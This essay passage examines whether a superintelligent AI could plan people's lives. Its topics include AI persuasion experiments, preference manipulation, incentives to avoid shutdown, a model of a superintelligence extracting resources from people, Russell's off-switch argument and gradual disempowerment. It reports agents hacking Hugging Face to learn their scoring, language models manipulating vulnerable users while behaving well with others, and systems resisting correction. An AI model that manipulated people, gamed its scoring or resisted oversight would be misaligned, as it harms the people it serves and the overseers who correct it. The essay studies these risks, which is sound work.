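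The proposition concerns a planner that improves its score on old data. A superintelligence could instead estimate how people would respond to each policy and choose the one with the best result after those responses. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this leads to a regress. The planner would have to model the tenants' model of the planner, then the planner's model of that, and so on until it stopped at some level.

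The regress can end at a stable point, where the forecast is still correct after people react to it. In the rent example, a planner that knows the formula can solve f = 10 + 0.5f and get 20 directly, without passing through 15, 17.5 and 18.75. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used similar reasoning to argue that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. If the outcome is a percentage that changes gradually with the forecast, at least one forecast must come true. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 100 cannot be too low, so the forecast and the outcome must match somewhere in that range. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

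A stable point may not exist if people react abruptly. Suppose all commuters avoid the 8.15 bus if the planner forecasts that it will be at least half full, and all take it otherwise. Any definite forecast will then be wrong. Real commuters tolerate different amounts of crowding, so their response would be more gradual and a correct forecast would probably exist.

There may be several forecasts that would each come true if published. Suppose 20 per cent of households will move to a new district whatever happens, 20 per cent will never move, and the other 60 per cent will move only if the planner forecasts that most households will. A forecast of 20 per cent comes true, and so does a forecast of 80 per cent. Even a superintelligence with perfect foresight would have to choose which forecast to publish, and its choice would decide whether the other 60 per cent move.

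The planner can find these points only if it knows how people would respond to forecasts it has never made. If all its past forecasts were between 10 and 30 per cent, its data might show no sign of the jump above 50. Trivedi and colleagues make a similar point about novelty, which seems to be their best answer to the reply. There has never been a superintelligent planner, so no one has records of how people behave under one. The planner could start with small trials and learn from them, but tenants would be learning at the same time.

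Knowing how people will respond is not always enough either. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that policymakers who have an agreed objective and know the size and timing of their policies' effects can still fall short of the best result if they always do what looks best at the time. This is because economic planning is "not a game against nature" but one against people who anticipate what the planner will do.

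Suppose the city wants to move 100 tenants out of a block, and each would leave for £5,000. The last few to stay could delay a valuable project, so once the others have gone, the planner does best to offer them £50,000 each. Tenants who foresee this will all refuse the first offer. If the planner ends up paying everyone £50,000, the bill is £5 million instead of £500,000. The planner already knows what the tenants will do, so better predictions won't help. It needs to convince them that the offer will never rise. A machine whose code tenants could inspect might do that better than a politician.

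Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer systems, could not apply to economic planning when people's expectations are rational. If this means that a model cannot include expectations at all, it is too pessimistic. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to include them and uses two existing models of the American economy to simulate the effects of different rates of money growth if people's expectations adjusted to each. But it assumes that people form their expectations rationally, and a real planner would have to find out how they actually form them.

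### People who do not want to be predicted

Tenants are harder to include in a plan when they have reasons to mislead the planner. If the planner pays reluctant households more to move, every household gains by seeming reluctant. The planner could look at what tenants do instead of what they say, but a tenant who knew this could turn down a flat she liked in order to seem reluctant.

People can also make themselves unpredictable. In some Markov games, the best policy is partly random, and a tenant's AI assistant could choose some of its moves with a device that even a superintelligence cannot predict. This hides each household's decision better than it hides the total. If 1,000 households each toss a coin to decide whether to accept an offer, the planner can expect about 500 acceptances, with a typical error of 16. If they all follow one secret toss, the planner gets either none or 1,000.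 Tenants who want to disrupt a plan therefore need to coordinate, and a planner has a reason to stop them from doing so or to learn the result of the toss from their phones.

How well the planner can predict the tenants' assistants depends partly on how far ahead of them it is. Two systems of similar ability cannot both run complete simulations of each other, because each simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself. A planner far ahead of the assistants could model them much better than they could model it. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders quickly remove any pattern they can exploit. But those traders are rivals of roughly similar ability, so markets are weaker evidence about a single system with no equal.

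The planner could also keep its forecasts secret, as Asimov's psychohistorians had to. People then couldn't react to the forecasts themselves, but they would still react to the rents and deposits that followed from them. They would also be unable to contest the forecasts.

### How persuasive are AI systems already?

A planner that cannot predict people well might instead try to shape their behaviour. In the example with two correct forecasts, it would only have to persuade enough households that most of their neighbours would move.

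The most thorough test of AI persuasion so far comes from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody was told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

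The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. Some were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and researched them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
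| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

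The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims. So a planner that wanted to persuade people would gain little by being truthful unless someone else checked what it said. Limiting the length and speed of its messages might protect tenants better than warning them to read carefully.

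In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If the effect on opinions faded at a steady rate, it halved roughly every three and a half months. To keep people in favour of a policy for years, a planner would probably have to keep talking to them, and nobody knows whether the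 tenth conversation works as well as the first. But some plans need only a short-lived change of mind. For example, a tenant might sign a lease on the evening of the conversation and go through with the move, even if she regrets it months later.

### Changing what people want

Objectives that count people's own purposes also face a problem when the planner can change those purposes through persuasion. Suppose a planner scores each plan by how many households end up with the home they want. Building the homes that 1,000 households want now would cost £50,000 per household. Persuading them to want flats that already stand empty would cost £500 per household. Both plans score 1,000, so the planner chooses the cheaper one, persuasion. The strong claim is false of this planner, because its objective consists only of satisfying people's wishes. But the planner still treats those wishes as something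 to adjust.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in 2022 with simulated users of a recommender system, a program that chooses what people see online. They showed that a system trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They also proposed estimating these shifts before release and penalising the unwanted ones, which requires somebody to decide which shifts are unwanted.

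In a 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence while behaving well with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. An average satisfaction score would hardly show the problem. Both studies used simulated people, so they demonstrate the incentive but provide little evidence of how far real preferences would move.

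The evidence from real people is more mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their opinions afterwards leaned towards that side. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that YouTube users moved from milder to more extreme channels over time. A 2021 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little evidence that YouTube's recommendations drove people to such content, and suggested that viewers' existing tastes explained much of the viewing. A change in what people watch is therefore weak evidence that a system changed their preferences.

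A designer could tell the planner to satisfy only the preferences people have today. The planner would then gain nothing by changing them, but it would also ignore a tenant who changed her mind for good reasons. The designer could instead let it count preferences that people would approve of on reflection, but it is unclear who should judge this, since the planner could influence the reflection too. Carroll and other colleagues compared eight such rules in 2024. Each either allowed some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be much use.

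### From single conversations to a whole population

In Hackenburg's experiments, each conversation had only one persuader, arguing for one side. In a city, the planner's messages would compete with messages from landlords, employers and the tenants' association, and some of those would also come from capable AI systems. The messages might cancel out, or the side with the better system might win. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies supplying the systems could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

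A planner would also struggle to get people's attention. The participants were paid volunteers who talked with a stranger for 14 minutes, and people who would refuse such a conversation may respond differently. The experiment did not compare AI with persuaders people already know and trust, such as a neighbour or family doctor.

People also influence each other. Suppose the planner persuades ten tenants directly, and every ten people persuaded then persuade five more. Those five persuade two or three others, and so on, until there are 20 converts in all. This is the same sum as in the rent example with e at 0.5. If neighbours instead react against the campaign, the total could be fewer than ten. The planner would need to know which case it was in, but an experiment that randomises individuals who never meet cannot distinguish between them.

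The Lucas critique also applies to the persuasion results. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine and had no reason to think it had plans for them. Earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. But a label on a message about national policy is much less alarming than learning that the assistant praising a new flat works for the system that is trying to move you out of your old one.

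Researchers could learn more by giving a persuasive system to some towns and not others and following both groups for several years. Residents would have to agree to take part, though, and knowing the system's purpose might change how they responded to it.

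## Would a capable system plan people's lives, and would people let it?

A system that could predict tenants' reactions and persuade them would still need a reason to do so, and intelligence does not provide one. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human player, but power over their opponents' lives would not help them win, because nothing outside the board affects the score.

### Why almost any goal favours control

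Most goals are less self-contained than chess. A system whose only objective was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and would prove none if an engineer switched it off. Most other goals also give a system reasons to gain resources and stay switched on, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Growiec relies on this idea when he argues that control helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that has to clean a factory and is more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs.

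In a simplified version of a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it and choose among 99 others. If the system's goal is equally likely to favour any of the 100 outcomes, there is a 99% chance that avoiding shutdown will serve that goal better. But this calculation assumes goals are chosen at random. Developers try to choose goals that make shutdown acceptable, and how often they succeed is an empirical question.

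People matter to such a system because they can obstruct it, for example by suing, striking or voting to cut its electricity supply. Even a system that did not care about them would have to plan for this resistance, and it could use payments or threats to reduce it.

AI systems have already taken control of things nobody gave them. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents did this mainly to find out how their test was scored. They were clearly seizing access as a means to a score, which is still far from wanting to run a city.

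Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system, depending on the system and its constraints. For example, an agent with a small budget and a short task has little to gain from reorganising the housing market.

### Why organise people at all?

A system with a reason to control its surroundings could organise the people in them, leave them alone or remove them. Suppose an indifferent system considers one household. Organising its members' work costs the system 10 a year and saves it the cost of having machines do the same work. Removing the household costs 30 a year in force and disruption and frees land and electricity worth 60 a year.

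| Cost of using machines instead | Organise the household | Leave it alone | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | −5 | 0 | 30 |

The system organises the household while machines are expensive and removes it once they are cheap. In the last row, the system would leave the household alone if removal cost 70 a year.

A system can have reason to pay for people's obedience even when their labour isn't worth paying for. Suppose machines cost 5, removing a household costs 70, and a household left alone does 20 a year of damage by protesting or cutting cables. Leaving it alone is now worth −20, removing it −10 and organising it −5, so organising it is the cheapest option.

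An indifferent system would therefore plan people's lives only while people were too weak to refuse and either useful or troublesome enough to be worth the effort. That period might be short if the system had good enough robots.

The motive to plan people's lives lasts much longer in a system built to look after them. A planner instructed to raise residents' health and incomes can't ignore the residents, because it measures its results by how they are doing. It doesn't need instrumental convergence to give it a reason to plan their lives, since a government or company has already told it to. A well-meaning planner with too narrow a measure of welfare may be the most likely to go on organising people indefinitely.

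### An economist's case for restraint

Thompson, an economist, asks what could restrain a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. In his example, it needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He then weakens the people's position step by step.

At first, people can punish theft, for instance by limiting the system's electricity or computing power. If punishing a theft would hurt them less than the theft itself, their threat is credible and the system buys zinc at the market price. Otherwise, it steals the zinc.

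Next, the system is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Taking everything would drive them away. The system does better to skim, which means taking only as much as people will put up with, if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If the system takes everything, it gains S in the first year and s in each later year, once people have moved. If it skims, it gains T each year. It values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, it skims as long as δ is at least 0.5.

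In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The formula stays the same, but s is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a ruler who expects to stay may tax his subjects rather than loot them, since he has an "encompassing interest" in what they produce. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies. It might commit to a fixed tax schedule so that people would dare to invest.

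In the last case, the system has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People respond by producing just enough for themselves. The system cannot steal zinc they have not produced, so it may pay for it in advance. Thompson took this idea from Peter Leeson's study of how communities in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. If the trade is worth 50 to the system and its next-best option is worth 30, the system will pay in advance as long as it values later deliveries at 60 per cent or more of immediate ones.

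| People's position | What a restrained system does | What restraint requires | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish it | buys at the market price | punishment costs people less than the theft | it steals |
| They can move to a rival | skims | patience, and a rival that takes less | it takes everything, and some production moves |
| They cannot leave | taxes | patience, and lower output after a theft | it takes everything, every year |
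| It has one chance to take | pays in advance | some patience | it ignores them, and they produce only for themselves |

Thompson writes that people's welfare worsens from each case to the next, but his payoffs show a different pattern. When restraint works, people get their best payoff in the first and last cases, because the system pays them in full, and the same lower payoff in the two middle cases. The real deterioration is between those two middle cases, and it happens only when restraint fails, because people robbed by a monopolist have no milder rival to turn to.

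The model also assumes that stealing today leaves less to take tomorrow. Suppose the system could seize the mines and run them with robots for a gain of 70 a year. With S at 100 and T at 60, it would then skim or tax only if δ were at least 1.33. Since δ is always below 1, it would seize the mines instead. Patience would strengthen this incentive, because the longer the system expected to own the mines, the more it would gain by seizing them.

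Thompson argues from comparative advantage that a superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc but still leave the mining to them, because it had better uses for its computing power. That would give it a reason to trade, but people might not be able to live on what it paid. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull ploughs, but tractors and lorries did their work for less than it cost to keep them. A system that could keep building computers would also run short of computing power less often than Thompson assumes.

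When the model works, it protects people's survival and output. Thompson argues that if a superintelligence enslaved people, a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised production. He takes this as a safeguard against gratuitous cruelty, but human slave-owners had the same interest in output, and many used violence to increase it. The arrangement he describes also exactly fits the strong claim, in which a planner arranges people's lives in detail and gives their own purposes no weight except as means.

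### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

Biology suggests a broader reason to doubt that a powerful system would subjugate people. Species with conflicting aims often settle into arrangements that destroy neither. Some cooperate, such as gelada monkeys and wolves in Ethiopia. The monkeys let the wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat but leave alone. A 2015 study found that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of attempts among the monkeys, against 25 per cent elsewhere. Other species avoid each other. Swimmers, for example, avoid jellyfish by leaving the water because that is easier than killing them all. Most species ignore each other, as people usually ignore plankton.

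Greater ability would not necessarily upset these arrangements. A technology that made it easy to exterminate jellyfish might also make it easy to keep them off the beach. Ability could also create new opportunities to cooperate. As Katja Grace argued in 2023, ants could clean and inspect places too small for people to reach, but people have no way to explain the job to them or agree on payment. A superintelligence could explain a job to people. It might hire them to search for rare plants, or to train its robots, before it considered building replacements for them.

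This is a fair reply to the assumption that a large gap in power always ends in conquest, but it has a weakness as an estimate of the odds. Most species that people ignore do not live on land that people want, whereas AI systems and people would need the same electricity, metals and building sites. When people did want the land, they raised the mammals they found useful and displaced others, usually without hating them. By a 2018 estimate, livestock make up about 60 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 4 per cent.

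Under this argument, domestication is also a tolerable outcome. A pet cat no longer has to hunt, and people under a superintelligence might live more comfortably than they could manage alone. But somebody else decides where the cat lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. If people were domesticated in this way, predictions of extinction would be wrong, but most of what people fear about a planned society would have happened.

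### Machines that are unsure what people want

A system's restraint would be more reliable if it did not depend on people being useful to the system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building restraint into the system's objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

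In 2017, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues showed why such a machine might let people stop it. Suppose a planner estimates that moving a family has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Moving them without asking is worth 2 on average. If the family always knows whether the move would be good for them, asking first is worth 6, because they will refuse a bad move. The planner does better when the family can refuse, so it has no reason to disable their veto.

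This calculation assumes that families never make mistakes. If the family gives the wrong answer in a fraction e of cases, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. This threshold equals the planner's own chance of error because, when the possible gain and loss are equal, asking is better only if the family is less likely to be wrong than the planner. A planner 95 per cent sure of its judgement would overrule a family that was wrong 6 per cent of the time. A superintelligence would presumably be right more often than people about many things, so its incentive to defer would weaken as it became powerful.

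Russell recommends that designers let the machine consider a very wide range of possible preferences, so that it never rules out the true ones. It would still stop asking once it was sure enough. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the machine's incentive to accept correction can also fail if programmers make mistakes in its model of people or its starting assumptions. The machine might then resist correction while apparently following the design.

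The design does not settle how to weigh one family's preferences against another's. A planner could also make preferences easier to satisfy by changing them, and AI systems have already proved more persuasive than expert debaters. Developers also don't build their leading systems this way. They train these systems on text and then reward answers and actions. This training does not produce an explicit objective whose uncertainty anyone can set or inspect.

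### Giving decisions away one at a time

An AI planner would not need to seize power if people kept delegating decisions to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seeking that control. Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers demand it, and partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled those roles, institutions would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Some oil-rich states already give their citizens little say, and a common explanation is that these states can fund themselves without taxing them.

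The changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profited from automation would have more money to lobby for looser rules, and AI-written news and entertainment might make the new arrangements seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because owners would still be competing with each other.

Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, applies similar reasoning to force. Ball leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, but he writes here in a personal capacity. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse to cooperate, and on taxpayers' willingness to pay. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could remove that dependence. People would then lose much of their power to insist on their rights, even if a constitution still guaranteed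 them.

Competition could push owners in the same direction. Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI also published as his personal view, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to withdraw. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that waits for human approval grows by 5 per cent a year while the other grows by 10. After 30 years, the automated company is about four times as large as the other, and about 80 per cent of their combined business is outside human control, even if the cautious managers never change their minds.

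The same could happen gradually in a city. Suppose officials check 1,000 of the planner's housing decisions every month and find 20 mistakes in the first year, but only two in the fifth. Checking costs as much as before, so the council cuts the staff who do it. When a serious mistake occurs ten years later, nobody at city hall has any experience of allocating flats.

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook expects a tipping point at which relying on human judgement no longer makes sense, after which people gradually lose the capacity for critical thinking, making decisions and even caring for each other. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found some evidence of lost skill in a narrow field. After the clinics began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in examinations done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised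 experiment, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and finding growths is a much narrower skill than running one's own life.

Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argued in 2023 that AI systems can deplete people's agency even when they do exactly what people intend, because they also influence those intentions. A tenant who always accepts good advice about her flat, her job and her friends may end up wanting mostly what was suggested to her. Their simple simulations of a program that learned which actions to recommend showed how such a loss of agency can occur. They want designers to protect people's future ability to choose as a separate goal, much as Heitzig and Potham's planner does by maximising human power. They also think that AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether that ability is intact, since people may not notice it weakening. People would then be leaving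 another decision to AI, perhaps the most important one.

People can delegate without becoming dependent. Passengers rely on pilots without losing control of their lives, and relying on a planner to time the buses could leave residents freer. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They count disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic way back remains. A city could test its dependence by asking whether it could still run the buses next week if it dismissed the planner tomorrow.

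People could also lose control through drift without anyone planning society. If thousands of companies and agencies each delegated to a different system, the result might resemble an automated market more than a planned society. People would be variables in many separate calculations, none of which covered society as a whole.

In an experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, people chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money among them, and over 60 per cent chose the algorithm. Yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. The sums were small and participants could choose who decided, but the result does not suggest that most people would refuse planning by an algorithm on principle.

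### The handover dispute of 2026

By late 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing in public about handover, the transfer of society's main decisions from people to AI systems. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies, because people thought this was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. This is one insider's impression of his colleagues' views.

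In early November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, according to the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also rejected a gradual handover. Altman said that preventing one would mean accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

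TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a post from later that month in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI systems that improved themselves without limit, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. If he is right about both, avoiding a handover means not building some systems. He did not say this, but he did think the industry would probably have to depart from its "default path". Some politicians went further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

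The accusation that some people favour handing power to AI rests mainly on unnamed sources. On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei hold this view. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises it as the belief that humans will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the account, saying that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains its Claude models to preserve it. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has also rejected the view.

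Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

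The leaders of all three companies publicly oppose a handover, but Ball told Axios that the idea is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and that some people there think it is good. Richard Sutton, a researcher outside these companies who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, openly defended the idea in a 2023 talk, arguing that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

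Commercial rivalry makes the statements harder to interpret. Amodei accused some competitors of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Axios's unnamed sources say those competitors privately worry that talk of ceding control will increase political opposition to the industry. The Tribune also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

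The most important disagreement is about whether governing can be separated from automating particular tasks. Amodei opposes AI governing the world but has mixed views on using it to automate tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governing consists largely of tasks. If AI systems drafted a city's laws, checked its budget and ranked its applicants for housing, councillors might still vote on everything but have no independent way to judge what they were voting on.

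Amodei accepts part of this. He thinks it would be unsafe for Claude to build one new model after another without meaningful human supervision, and he would consider slowing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He is less settled on autonomous weapons. He refused to let Anthropic's existing models run them, but has written that they might one day be needed to defend democracy. These weapons would also replace soldiers, and according to Ball, soldiers' ability to refuse orders has helped keep governments dependent on their people.

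Some commentators think AI companies are heading for a handover of control to AI simply because they have no better plan. They consider every alternative so far either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. As an alternative, Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed that people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones from getting ahead. He believes people would lose control on the present path and that his proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

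A plan may be possible even though no one has finished one. Societies already make some decisions more slowly than they could, for the sake of legitimacy. Many countries use juries, although professional judges would be quicker, and no country lets a polling company appoint its government, however accurate its forecasts. A city could insist that residents decide where to build and who may be moved, even if the planner would choose better. Its economy would then grow more slowly, and unless rival cities accepted the same limits, its residents would have to keep choosing to be poorer than their neighbours.
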